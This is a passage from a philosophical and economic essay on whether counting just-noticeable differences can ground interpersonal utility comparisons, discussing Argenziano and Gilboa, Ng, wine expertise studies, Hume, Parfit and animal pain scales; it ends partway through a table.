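where ≻₀ stands for society's preferences and ≻ᵢ for the person's own. Society has a threshold as well, δ₀. This may sound odd, but it only means that some differences are too small for society to worry about, as when a tax office rounds to the nearest pound.

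Their theorem states that Consistency holds exactly when two things are true. First, social utility, u₀, depends only on individual utilities and rises continuously with each of them. Second, if we consider only allocations that differ by a whole number of steps for each person, then

u₀(x) = c + Σᵢ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ),

where c is a constant. In other words, society divides each person's utility by that person's threshold and adds up the results.

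To sketch the proof, suppose A's situation improves by exactly one threshold. A doesn't prefer the new situation, since a preference requires more than one threshold, so by Consistency social utility rises by at most δ₀. If the improvement is even slightly larger, A does prefer the new situation, and social utility must rise by more than δ₀. Because social utility changes continuously, an improvement of exactly one threshold must raise it by exactly δ₀. The same reasoning applies to B, so a one-threshold step for either person raises social utility by the same amount. Adding these steps one at a time gives the formula.

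It's surprising that such a modest assumption leads to a sum. The result depends mostly on the requirement that society should have no preference when the person has none. Argenziano and Gilboa note that without it, society could count each of B's steps as two of A's, or use a rule that isn't a sum.

That requirement rules out giving priority to people who are badly off. If society counted each of B's steps double, an improvement of three-quarters of a step for B would be worth one and a half steps to society, so society would prefer a change that B didn't notice. Someone who thinks the worst off should come first therefore has a reason to reject Consistency, even if they agree that society should usually ignore unnoticeable changes.

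### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives an exact sum only for whole steps. If a change gives A one and a half steps and takes one and a quarter from B, the theorem doesn't determine whether social utility rises or falls. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest narrowing these gaps by using thresholds for lower and lower success rates. A difference that people detect 51% of the time defines a much smaller step than one they detect 75% of the time. This would require Consistency to hold at every success rate, and further assumptions about how the different scales fit together.

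The weights would also need to agree across success rates. In the climate chambers, the threshold at 95% accuracy was about 2.4 times the threshold at 75%. If everyone's threshold rose by the same factor, A would still have twice as many steps as B. But if B's attention sometimes wanders, B might need a much larger difference to be right 95% of the time. The comparison would then depend on which success rate the experimenter chose.

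The theorem also assumes that for every bundle of goods, each person would find some other bundle noticeably better and another noticeably worse. So nobody has a best or worst possible state, and there is no limit to the number of steps anyone could gain or lose. The theorem therefore can't show that A has a greater capacity for welfare than B. It can compare particular changes, such as a move to a quiet office, but step 4 of the discrimination model is about how much a being could gain overall.

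Someone with diabetes may prefer the cup labeled as having slightly less sugar, even though both cups taste the same. If choices include preferences based on conceptual discrimination, this person's threshold could be much smaller than a taste test would show. An economist who counts steps from choices and a psychologist who counts them from taste tests could then give the same person very different weights.

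### Goodman, Markowitz and Ng

In 1952, four years before Luce's article, the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz proposed adding up noticeable steps. They assumed that each person can sort the options into a finite number of levels. If society treats everyone alike and considers only how many levels each person moves up or down, it should choose the option with the highest total. For example, a policy that moves one person up three levels and another down two would be an improvement.

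Goodman and Markowitz assumed fairly directly that a level counts the same for everyone. In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive this from a principle about majorities, which he calls the Weak Majority Preference Criterion in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Under this criterion, for an even number of people, x is socially better than y if at least half of them prefer x and nobody prefers y.

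An example with four people illustrates Ng's proof. Suppose Ann and Ben each gain one threshold of welfare, while Cat and Dan each lose one. If Ann and Ben gained slightly more, they would notice, and society would have to approve. If Cat and Dan lost slightly more, they would notice, and society would have to disapprove. So if social welfare changes continuously, it must stay the same when each gain and loss is exactly one threshold.

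If we repeat the change with different pairs, so that Ann and Cat gain a step while Ben and Dan lose one, social welfare again stays the same. Ben and Cat are back where they started, Ann is two steps up and Dan is two steps down. So taking two steps from any one person and giving them to another makes no difference to social welfare, as we would expect if welfare is the sum of everyone's steps.

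Ng calls his result an unweighted sum, and Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs a weighted one, but the difference is mostly in the units. Ng has already measured utility in noticeable steps, so each person's utility counts equally. Argenziano and Gilboa start with scales of any size and use weights to convert them into steps. Both would count the quiet office as 20 steps for A and 10 for B.

A larger difference is in what the steps measure. Argenziano and Gilboa want to rely on choices alone. Ng thinks happiness is ultimately the only thing valuable in itself, and in this essay he sets aside cases in which people's preferences and happiness diverge. His version is more relevant to a hedonist, but choices are only indirect evidence of happiness. A tired shopper who can't be bothered to compare two coffees may choose at random even if she would enjoy one noticeably more.

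### Taking a cent that nobody misses

Argenziano and Gilboa's main objection to Ng's criterion concerns losses that people don't notice. Suppose the government moves one cent from Dan, who is too rich to notice the loss, to Ann, who is poor enough to notice the gain. Ann prefers the transfer and Dan has no preference, so in a society of two, Ng's criterion implies that the transfer is an improvement. Consistency doesn't imply this, because it applies only when one person's situation changes, and the transfer changes both people's situations.

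Argenziano and Gilboa think there is something deceptive about such transfers, because Dan may notice the loss if the government keeps making them. Ng finds it compelling that a preference people can perceive should outweigh a loss that others can't. The dispute affects the final result less than it seems to. If a thousand of these transfers gave Ann hundreds of steps and took only three from Dan, the whole $10 transfer would raise welfare by Argenziano and Gilboa's formula, even though Dan would notice losing $10. They avoid assuming that society may take unnoticed amounts from Dan, but their conclusion still allows it to take larger amounts.

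A different version involves many donors. Suppose everyone else in a city of a million people gives Ann one cent. None of them notices the loss, but Ann becomes almost $10,000 richer. If society had to approve whenever one person noticeably gained and nobody noticeably lost, it would have to approve of this. It would also have to approve if everyone then gave a cent to Ben, and to each of the others in turn. By the end, society would have approved of every change, but everyone would have the same amount of money as at the start, because each person would have given away as much as they had received.

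Ng's criterion avoids this cycle because it applies only when at least half of the people gain noticeably, and Consistency avoids it because it doesn't apply when several people's situations change at once. But neither principle directly determines how much the million tiny losses matter. If the sum held for fractions of a step, and each donor lost a hundredth of a step by giving up a cent, the donors would lose about 10,000 steps in total. Ann would have to gain more than that for the scheme to be worthwhile.

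This is awkward for the first step of the discrimination model, which says that a being can prefer one state to another only if it can tell them apart. None of the donors has a preference about losing a cent, but the losses still have to count for something, or a series of them could ruin a donor without ever reducing the donor's welfare. The coffee has the same structure, since the drinker doesn't mind any one addition of sugar but does mind all of them together. A defender can accept step 1 and say that preferences reveal utility only above a threshold, but must then accept that a difference too small for someone to have a preference about can still matter to their welfare.

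### Measuring steps of happiness

In 1996 Ng published an exploratory survey that measured happiness in just-perceivable increments, with zero as a neutral state, neither happy nor unhappy. Researchers usually ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. If everyone counted noticeable increments from the same neutral point, their answers would at least have a common definition.

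People who share a definition may still be unable to apply it. A coffee drinker can taste two cups one after the other, and an experimenter can repeat the test until the success rate is clear. But someone who says that yesterday was 12 steps above neutral has to remember a whole day and imagine a series of days, each slightly worse than the last. Their answer may depend more on how they handle an unfamiliar question than on how many differences they could detect.

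It is also unclear what a step would be for many of the things people value. Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, points out that outcomes such as status, intellectual stimulation and self-worth can matter to someone without engaging any of the senses. A psychologist can sweeten coffee by a hundredth of a cube at a time, but has no similar way to give a scientist slightly more recognition and ask whether she notices. The scientist's choices might still reveal a threshold for recognition, but only if someone could offer her enough closely spaced alternatives.

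### Does finer discrimination deserve more weight?

Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected to Goodman and Markowitz's proposal on ethical grounds. They saw no evident reason why someone who can tell more levels apart should have a stronger claim. Sen observed that a person might distinguish only a few levels but care deeply about the difference between them. Counting levels would give her less weight than someone who distinguishes many levels but hardly cares which one she gets.

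In the quiet office example, A's 20 steps might mean that noise is twice as bad for A as for B, or only that A divides the same range more finely, as the being with ten temperatures may do. Only the first explanation clearly gives A a stronger claim to the office. The theorem treats both cases the same way because it compares people only by their thresholds.

Counting steps also conflicts with a condition of Arrow's 1951 theorem, that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. To count the steps between one cube of sugar and five, an experimenter needs the cups in between, even if nobody could choose them. This objection is less serious for someone who wants to compare strengths of preference, because the extra cups can be thought of as marks on a ruler that help measure the distance between the two options.

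Argenziano and Gilboa reply to the ethical objection with cases in which counting noticeable steps seems to favour the person in greater need. Most people would give a reserved parking space to a disabled driver. They suggest that such a driver probably notices every extra 100 metres and every stair, while someone who walks easily may not, so the space is worth more noticeable steps to the disabled driver. They make a similar argument for progressive taxation. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents will buy, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice a 501st dollar.

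If people's intuitions about parking and taxes depend on how much a change matters to each person, and thresholds measure this, then we could use thresholds, which are observable, in place of a vague judgement. Argenziano and Gilboa don't claim this always works. They admit that giving more weight to sensitive people can seem outrageous, as when a connoisseur gets the better of two wines, and they think some cases need a model that includes changes over time.

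In the parking example, unlike in the objection, the disabled driver notices each extra 100 metres because walking that far is painful or exhausting. This ability to detect small differences results from the need and is not an additional reason to meet it. If the driver had an implant that measured distance to the nearest metre, and didn't mind walking, the case for the parking space would disappear.

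Some kinds of need make people less sensitive. A woman with severe depression might distinguish only between unbearable days and slightly less unbearable ones, so a treatment that moved her from one to the other would improve her life by a single noticeable step. A healthy colleague might notice three steps of improvement from a better office chair. Counting steps would rank the chair above the treatment, which suggests that the parking example works because of what causes the driver's sensitivity. To decide which cases are like parking, we already need some idea of how much is at stake for each person.

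### Other ways to choose a unit

Luce doesn't seem to have thought that thresholds solved the problem of comparing utility between people. In 1957, a year after his article on semiorders, he and Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to lack an "outside thing" that two people could both measure and that would let us relate their units of utility.

Economists are still looking for ways to make such comparisons without thresholds. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2025), Mononen tries to infer them from society's preferences. The method applies when society considers a range of possible weights for its members and judges each option by the weights that make it look worst. In many such cases, society's choices reveal people's utilities and the weights it gives them. The result doesn't use noticeable differences, so it neither supports nor undermines counting them. The method doesn't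 work for ordinary utilitarianism, where a change in someone's weight can't be distinguished from a change in the scale of their utility.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, take up Luce and Raiffa's idea of an outside thing. They look for a change that society could make to any situation and that raises everyone's utility by the same number of units. In the simplest case, the change is an extra amount of some good. If φₜ(x) is situation x with t more units of the good, then the good is a common unit when

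u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every person's utility function u. The good doesn't have to be a physical commodity, and it might be a proportional increase in everything people have. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who compares people only in such a unit, and otherwise follows conditions like Arrow's, must rank situations by the sum of everyone's utilities. They don't claim that the unit measures what people feel.

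Often more than one common unit is available, and the choice of unit can change society's ranking of the options. Suppose a sports centre can open either its pool or its gym for one more hour a week. Alice values an hour of the pool as much as two hours of the gym, and Ben values an hour of the gym as much as two hours of the pool.

| Unit of comparison | Value of an extra pool hour (Alice + Ben) | Value of an extra gym hour (Alice + Ben) | Better choice |
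|---|---|---|---|
| One gym hour | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Pool |
| One pool hour | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | Gym |

Both units are valid, and Alice's and Ben's preferences are the same whichever is used. Using an hour of the gym as the unit treats that hour as equally valuable to both of them, which makes Alice's preference for the pool look large. Using an hour of the pool instead makes Ben's preference for the gym look large. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among several available units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

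Money can fail to be a common unit of welfare even when everyone faces the same prices. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. If a planner measures the households' losses in a valid common unit, the first reform does less harm, with a total loss of about 0.65 compared with 0.88 for the second. If the planner instead converts each household's utility into money at a fixed set of prices, the second reform does less harm, with a total loss of about 1.31 compared with 1.55 for the first. These money values can't all be expressed in any common unit, so Caradonna and Raines consider it incoherent to add them up without some further ethical assumption.

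Counting noticeable steps would settle whether Alice and Ben should get an extra hour in the pool or in the gym. Suppose Alice notices smaller changes in the pool's opening hours than Ben does, so an extra hour there is worth four steps to her and one to him. An extra hour in the gym is worth two steps to each of them. The pool would get the hour, with a total of five steps to the gym's four. This seems reasonable if Alice notices more because swimming matters more to her. But if she notices more because she checks the timetable more carefully, it is hard to see why Ben should lose his hour in the gym.

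## The wine expert and the ordinary drinker

People can learn to notice smaller differences. Someone who takes a wine course may at first taste only "red" and later be able to tell a Rioja from a Chianti. We can then compare one person before and after the course, which is easier than comparing Alice with Ben. If step 3 is right, the new discriminations should bring new preferences. If step 4 is right, those preferences should give the drinker more to gain.

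The wine connoisseur in Argenziano and Gilboa's example is a hard case for their proposal. She and a layperson are dividing two bottles between them, one exquisite and one lesser. She perceives many steps between the wines and the layperson perceives few, so she gets the better bottle if we count steps.

Argenziano and Gilboa think this seems unfair because we believe the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, usually by drinking it. The connoisseur may have a refined palate only because she was rich enough to afford good wine, and the rule would then give her more of it.

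### Teaching the layperson

To allow for learning, Argenziano and Gilboa add a second period. Each person's utility, measured in noticeable steps, is

u = log(1 + x₁) + A log(1 + w₁) + log(1 + x₂) + [A + B(1 − e^(−w₁))] log(1 + w₂),

where x is the amount of ordinary wine the person drinks, w is the amount of good wine, and the subscripts give the period. A is the person's sensitivity to good wine at the start, and B is their ability to acquire a taste for it. Someone who drinks no good wine in the first period still has sensitivity A in the second. The more they drink in the first period, the closer their sensitivity gets to A + B.

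Suppose two good bottles arrive in each period and no bottle can be split. The connoisseur has a sensitivity of 3 and nothing left to learn, so her B is zero. The layperson starts with a sensitivity of 1. If the connoisseur drinks both bottles, she gets 3 log 3, or about 3.3 steps. If they have one each, the total is 3 log 2 + log 2, or about 2.8. So if there is only one period, the connoisseur should have both bottles.

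With two periods, giving the layperson a bottle in the first raises his sensitivity in the second from 1 to 1 + 0.63B. The table leaves out ordinary wine, which is the same under every plan.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connoisseur gets both bottles each time | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One bottle each, slow learner (B = 2) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| One bottle each, quick learner (B = 3) | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

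Teaching the layperson loses half a step in the first period, and with these numbers it raises the total only if his B is above about 2.4, because a slower learner improves too late to make up the loss. If there were a third period and his taste stayed at the level it had reached, teaching him would give a total of 10.1 steps, against 9.9 otherwise. Argenziano and Gilboa likewise expect the case for teaching to get stronger as the number of periods grows. They add that society might invest in teaching children about art even if only some of them acquired a taste for it, because those children would gain steps for the rest of their lives.

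This deals with only part of the complaint about unfairness. If the layperson had a poor sense of smell and could never learn, his B would be zero and the connoisseur would always get both good bottles. Anyone who also finds that unfair must have a reason unrelated to learning.

The model also assumes that learning does no harm. B can only add to a person's utility, and ordinary wine gives everyone the same number of steps whatever they have learned. But someone used to good wine may enjoy ordinary wine less. Suppose the quick learner also drinks nine ordinary bottles in the second period, worth log 10, or 2.3 steps, under the formula. Teaching him adds 0.27 of a step before rounding. If it also reduces his enjoyment of the nine bottles by more than about 12%, he loses more than he gains.

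### Hume on delicate taste

David Hume took the harm more seriously in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion*. He began with people who have what he called delicacy of passion, which makes them feel every event strongly and gives them livelier joys and sharper sorrows than calm people. Hume believed that anyone who could choose would rather be calm. He argued that we have little control over our luck and that great pains are much more common than great pleasures. He also thought that a misfortune leaves people with delicacy of passion unable to enjoy ordinary things, which make up most of happiness.

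Delicacy of taste similarly affects how people respond to poems, pictures and conversation. A reader who has it enjoys a masterly line intensely, but a careless line disgusts her just as much. Hume concluded that such delicacy "enlarges the sphere both of our happiness and misery". The being that could tell ten temperatures apart likewise had more to gain and more to lose than the one that could tell fewer apart.

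Hume still thought people should cultivate delicacy of taste, mainly because we largely choose our own books, amusements and company, even though we can't choose our luck. Choice also matters in the heated rooms, where finer discrimination brought no expected gain as long as neither being controlled the heating. If each can set its own temperature, the finer being satisfies nine preferences and the coarser being satisfies one. So by this count, finer discrimination gives a being more to gain, provided it can get what it prefers.

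This argument works better for poetry than for wine. A reader with delicate taste can borrow the best poems from a library, but a drinker who learns to love £60 bottles on a salary that pays for £8 ones has become more sensitive to something she can't control. Hume said that a person of taste gets more enjoyment from a poem than from the most expensive luxury.

Hume also thought good taste makes people calmer because it strengthens their judgement, so that many things that upset others seem trivial to them. He first suggested that it might extinguish the passions altogether, but then corrected himself and said it makes us more sensitive to tender and agreeable feelings and less capable of rough ones.

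Hume's last reason concerns friendship, where the disadvantage of finer judgement is easier to see. Borrowing from the French writer Fontenelle, he compared judgement to a clock. An ordinary clock is good enough to tell the hours, but only an elaborate one can show the seconds. People with ordinary judgement are happy to talk to anyone sensible, and never miss a companion who leaves. A person with finer judgement enjoys only a few people's company, because he notices how far everyone else falls short. Hume thought this was a good thing, since such a person cares more deeply about the friends he has. But someone who moved to a town where he knew nobody would be better off with ordinary judgement.

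### Price and enjoyment in blind tastings

Hume relied on his own observation of people with good taste. Wine research offers some measurements, but they don't settle the matter. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings in the United States. The 506 tasters tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Each taster answered "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

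About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The lines that Goldstein and colleagues fitted to the data imply these average ratings:

| Price of bottle | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $50 | 2.15 | 2.24 |

Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, while trained tasters seemed to like them more. The difference between the two groups was larger than chance would easily explain. But the evidence that trained tasters preferred expensive wine is weak, because a pattern at least this strong would appear nearly one time in ten even if price made no difference to them.

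Trained tasters are expected to give lower ratings than untrained tasters to wines that cost less than $25.70, where the lines cross. Nearly all the wine in the study was cheaper than that. When the researchers left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths, the remaining bottles cost between $6 and $15. Training was associated with a small advantage on the wines people seldom drank at these tastings, but on the wines they usually drank it was associated with a larger disadvantage, which Argenziano and Gilboa's formula leaves out.

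A low rating doesn't have to mean less pleasure. A trained taster may tick "Okay" because she is comparing the wine with better ones she has had, even if she enjoys it as much as the untrained taster who ticks "Good". Training also may not have caused the difference in ratings. People who already find cheap wine dull may be more likely to take a course, and Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the experts acquired their taste or had an innate ability that led them to train. Price and training together explained only about half of one per cent of the variation in ratings, so neither is much help in predicting whether a particular person will like a particular wine.

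### Whether tasters can tell the wines apart

Goldstein and colleagues also describe experiments in which a researcher named Weil gave people three glasses, two of them containing the same wine, and asked which was the odd one out. Of the tasters, 41% were right when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% were right when they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. One wine in each pair cost roughly ten times as much as the other. Among the tasters who picked the right glass, only about half preferred the supposedly better wine.

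Goldstein and colleagues take this to mean that even people who can tell the wines apart are as likely to prefer one as the other. That would be a problem for anyone who thinks there is a right answer about which wine is better, but not for step 2, because a person who prefers the cheaper wine still has a preference.

The result is also less informative than it looks. Suppose a tenth of the tasters could tell the reserve wine from the regular one and the rest guessed. Then 10% would be right because they tasted the difference, and another 30% would be right by luck. Three-quarters of the successful tasters would have been guessing, and we would expect guessers to split evenly between the two wines.

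Another study offers better evidence that people can detect a quality in wine without preferring wines that have it. In *Consumers Associate High-Quality (Fine) Wines with Complexity, Persistence, and Unpleasant Emotional Responses*, untrained consumers rated white wines for qualities such as complexity and how long the fragrance lasted. Their ratings were similar to those of a semi-trained panel, so they could recognise features that experts value, but they preferred fruity, flowery wines with a smooth feel. A course might teach such a person to prefer the complex wine, but that would reverse one of her preferences without giving her any more of them.

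Experts may also make fewer reliable distinctions than their scores suggest. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, studied between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines at a time, some in triplicate, poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges consistently put the identical samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold.

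This matters for counting steps, because a judge who uses 20 scores has not shown that she can distinguish 20 levels of quality. If she gives the same wine a bronze at eleven o'clock and a gold at noon, the difference between bronze and gold may be less than one step for her. She may still be good at telling the flavours apart and unreliable only in judging how good they are, in which case her sensory discrimination would be much finer than her evaluative discrimination. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If this is true of experts in general, training may add more to what Hume called "misery" than to what he called "happiness".

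### Whether expertise dulls feeling

Even a judge who gave the same wine the same score every time might not enjoy wine more than anyone else. Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021), in *Emotionally Numb*, report that consumers' emotional responses become less intense as they become expert in something they do for pleasure. Their evidence comes from more than 700,000 consumers and 6 million observations.

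Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021), an article from the business school where two of the researchers work, explains that they measured emotion with a program that scores words from zero to nine for emotional strength. "Loved" gets 8.26 and "enjoyable" gets 6.58. In 13 years of film reviews, professional critics scored 0.126 lower on average than members of the public, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the reviews were. The difference is small, about a thirteenth of the gap between "loved" and "enjoyable".

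The researchers also followed people who posted tasting notes on wine and beer websites, which gives better evidence about the effects of learning because it compares people with their earlier selves. With each additional wine or beer a user reviewed, the language in their notes became a little less emotional, whether or not they liked the drink. Hume expected delicate taste to strengthen both pleasure and disgust. If the notes are a guide to feeling, both become weaker, and an expert may have more levels of enjoyment within a smaller range.

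A wine expert might find the five-hundredth wine less exciting because of repetition rather than knowledge. An experiment with 601 people helps separate the two. Everyone chose adjectives to describe six photographs, took a short course on either photography or wine tasting, and then described six more photographs. People who took the photography course and said they had applied it chose words that were about 0.1 points less emotional than before. Those who took the wine course hardly changed, and neither did those who took the photography course but didn't apply it. The comparison between people who applied the photography course and those who didn't is weaker than the others, because they decided for themselves whether to use what they had learned.

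A lesson on composition and colour might also change the words people choose without changing what they feel. In another experiment, with 196 people, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about photography again chose less emotional words than novices. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked people to concentrate on their feelings. Rocklage and colleagues conclude that using expertise dulls emotion and that experts can recover it by setting their analysis aside. But the experts may have had the same feelings all along and mentioned them only when asked.

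Measuring the body could help decide between these explanations. *Is wine an emotional object?* reports that the heart rate, skin conductance and facial expressions of 65 connoisseurs tasting seven red Bordeaux wines varied with how pleasant and how exciting the wines were, but the study had no novices for comparison. *Wine as an Emotional and Aesthetic Object* (Elali, de Revel and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 20 oenologists, 20 musicians and 20 novices tasted six red wines. If oenologists describe the wines coolly but their hearts respond as strongly as novices' do, the numbness is probably only in their words. The paper's abstract gives no results, but it cites conflicting research on art, in which one study found that expertise weakens emotional reactions and another found that it makes little difference to them.

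Some wine research suggests the opposite. *Consumption Context Effects on Fine Wine Consumer Segments’ Liking and Emotions* compares "Wine Enthusiasts" with two groups of less involved drinkers, "Aspirants" and "No Frills". The enthusiasts gave Shiraz wines an average liking score of 6.3, and the No Frills group gave them 5.9. Most of the difference came from gold-medal wines. *Is wine an emotional object?* mentions research with the same three groups in which the more knowledgeable and involved drinkers also reported stronger positive emotions.

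Both sets of results could be right. The people who become enthusiasts are probably the ones who loved wine most to begin with. An enthusiast might still enjoy a gold-medal Shiraz more than most people do, but less than she enjoyed her first one. For step 4, the comparison with her earlier self matters more, and of these wine studies, only the one based on tasting notes makes it. That study does not support the idea that learning to discriminate increases what a drinker can feel.

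### Wants that training creates

Even if training does create new preferences and the drinker can afford to satisfy all of them, it doesn't follow that she is better off. Parfit's addict example, from *Reasons and Persons*, shows why. Someone offers to make you addicted to a drug and to supply you with it for life. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you will be able to have one at once. Neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait. The rest of your life will go on as before.

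If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, you should accept the addiction. Parfit thought hardly anyone would see this as an improvement. He concluded that a desire theory should count only what he called global preferences, which are about whole parts of one's life or all of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even knowing they would always have the drug.

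On Parfit's proposal, a wine course benefits someone who wants a life that includes a cultivated taste for wine. It may not benefit a waiter whose employer makes him take it and who would rather have stayed content with the house red. In both cases, the dozens of new preferences between bottles add nothing by themselves. The waiter might also be glad of the course once he has taken it, and it is unclear whether his earlier or later global preference should then count.

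The philosopher Christoph Fehige went further in "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998), arguing that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good at all. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate gains a satisfied preference, but we have done her no favour. Fehige thought that avoiding frustrated preferences is what matters, and that having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference.

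If Fehige is right, step 4 is false, because finer discrimination would increase only what a being has to lose. Suppose each frustrated preference counts as minus one and each satisfied preference as zero. A being that distinguishes ten temperatures then scores zero at the top of its scale, and so does a being that distinguishes two. At the seventh level from the bottom, the finer being has three frustrated preferences and scores minus three. Its score can fall to minus nine but never rise above zero. Hume's advice to choose things within our control would at best keep the loss to zero.

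Fehige's view implies that giving a pianist a pill that removed all her desires would be as good for her as satisfying them all. Few people would accept this about their own lives, even if they agree with him about Kate and the tree.

One could reply that wine differs from Parfit's drug and Kate's tree because drinking it is a new and enjoyable experience. I think this is right, but the benefit then comes from pleasure rather than from satisfying new preferences. Suppose Maria can take one of two courses, and either would make her want Barolo equally strongly and lead her to drink the same amount. After the first, she would enjoy it more than she has ever enjoyed a wine, but after the second, she would enjoy it no more than the wine she drank before. She would gain equally many new preferences from either course and satisfy them all, yet only the first seems to do her any good.

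A defender of preference-based welfare can say that Maria already wanted to enjoy herself before she took either course, and that only the first course satisfied this desire. That may explain the difference without giving up the preference view. But then the benefit comes from that earlier desire and doesn't depend on how many new preferences the course created.

Whether pleasure can be separated from preference depends on what pleasure is. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) finds two accounts of pleasure in the classical utilitarians. Bentham held that all pleasures share a quality of feeling pleasant. The other account, which Sumner traces to James Mill and which Henry Sidgwick stated most clearly, is that pleasures may have nothing in common except that we like them or want them to continue. On Bentham's account, the reply is plainly hedonist, because the Barolo benefits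 Maria by how it feels.

The other account makes pleasure itself depend on a kind of preference, as Heathwood's does. It can still distinguish Barolo from Parfit's drug, because the addict wants the injection without liking the experience of having it. But it makes Fehige's challenge harder to answer. The first course gave Maria a liking for a taste and then supplied the taste. If creating a preference and then satisfying it never does any good, this shouldn't have done Maria any good. So anyone who accepts the account and thinks she benefited must hold that some created preferences are good to satisfy, namely preferences for an experience one is currently having. Such a preference is good to have in proportion to how much Maria likes the taste, and she could like it enormously without being able to tell one Barolo from another.

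Asking experts whether they gained from their training may be unreliable, even though they have been both novices and experts. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for comparing any two pleasures, which was to rely on the judgement of people who know both. A sommelier who says she would never go back is judging with the taste her training gave her, and she has to remember how much she enjoyed wine before it. Her preference may not show that she is better off, since Parfit's addict, asked first thing in the morning, would also say that he wanted his injection.

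## Animals with simple nervous systems: more steps or a wider scale

A sommelier can try to remember what wine was like before her training, but no one can remember being another species. To compare species, researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as how finely an animal responds to different degrees of injury. If a pig can distinguish 100 levels of pain and a shrimp only ten, step 4 implies that the pig has more at stake, but whether it does depends on how far apart the levels are.

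### Range and resolution

An animal's range is the distance between the worst and the best state it can feel. Its resolution is how finely it distinguishes levels within that range. The table compares three imaginary animals. It covers only the painful part of their ranges and assumes that we could somehow measure all three in the same units of felt pain, with zero meaning no pain.

| Scale of pain | Steps | Size of each step | Pairs of levels to rank | Worst pain |
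|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 in 10 steps | 10 | 1 | 55 | 10 |
| 0 to 10 in 100 steps | 100 | 0.1 | 5,050 | 10 |
| 0 to 100 in 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

The animal with 100 steps ranks first by number of steps, and the animal whose pain goes up to 100 ranks first by range. In each ranking, the other two animals tie.

Suppose all three animals are in the worst pain they can feel, and a vet has one dose of painkiller that would completely relieve one of them. The dose would spare the animal with the wide scale 100 units of pain, and either of the others only 10. If the vet counted noticeable steps, as Edgeworth did, she would treat the animal with 100 steps and leave the one with the wide scale in ten times as much pain.

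Someone who holds a preference-based view of welfare can avoid this mistake. The animal with the wide scale presumably has the strongest desire for its pain to stop, and most desire theorists take the strength of a desire into account. The animal with 5,050 pairs has an advantage only if we count preferences and ignore their strength.

A species' range can also mean either the feelings its members could possibly have or the feelings they commonly have. Jason Schukraft draws this distinction in a 2020 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In his example, pigs and chickens could both reach −100 and +100 in extreme circumstances, but pigs normally stay between −90 and +90 and chickens between −10 and +10. If it is hard to move an animal beyond its usual limits, a farm reform will typically do more for a pig than for a chicken.

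### Compression and expansion

In a 2024 book chapter, Adam Shriver described two ways evolution could add levels to an animal's scale of pain, crediting both to an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. On the compression account, the ends of the scale stay where they were and the new levels subdivide it, while on the expansion account, the new levels push the ends further apart.

An animal whose pain scale runs from 0 to 10 in 10 steps could gain 90 more steps in two ways. Under compression, the scale would still run from 0 to 10, but in 100 smaller steps. Under expansion, the steps would keep their size and the scale would run from 0 to 100. The animal would do equally well either way on a test of how many levels it can distinguish, but its worst pain would be ten times as great under expansion. Step 4 of the argument needs something like expansion, and Shriver saw no particular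 reason to assume expansion rather than compression.

One argument for expansion (a wider scale) is that an animal with many decisions to make needs many levels of feeling. With only three levels of pleasure, it could hardly rank eating, mating, sleeping and running away. But compression (smaller steps on the same scale) would also provide more levels. Schukraft has suggested that smaller steps might be the more efficient solution because of the Weber-Fechner law of perception.

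Suppose an animal notices a change in a pain signal only when the signal gets at least 10% stronger, and that its scale has 25 such steps. To add another 25 at the top, its strongest signal would have to become about 11 times as strong (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). To fit them into the existing scale, the animal would need to notice differences of about 5%. Adding finer steps might take fewer biological resources than widening the scale. But nobody knows whether Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference is a constant percentage of the signal, applies to how bad pain feels, or what a nervous system would need to halve that percentage.

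### Four combinations

In 2025 Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who develop measures of animal welfare, asked whether the first animals to feel anything could have felt extreme pain. They call their discussion speculative and note that they are not neuroscientists. They treat the range and resolution of pain as independent, which gives four possible kinds of early pain.

| Range | Resolution | What the animal would feel | How this might have evolved |
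|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | A few mild levels | Weak signals use little energy and can still trigger strong reactions |
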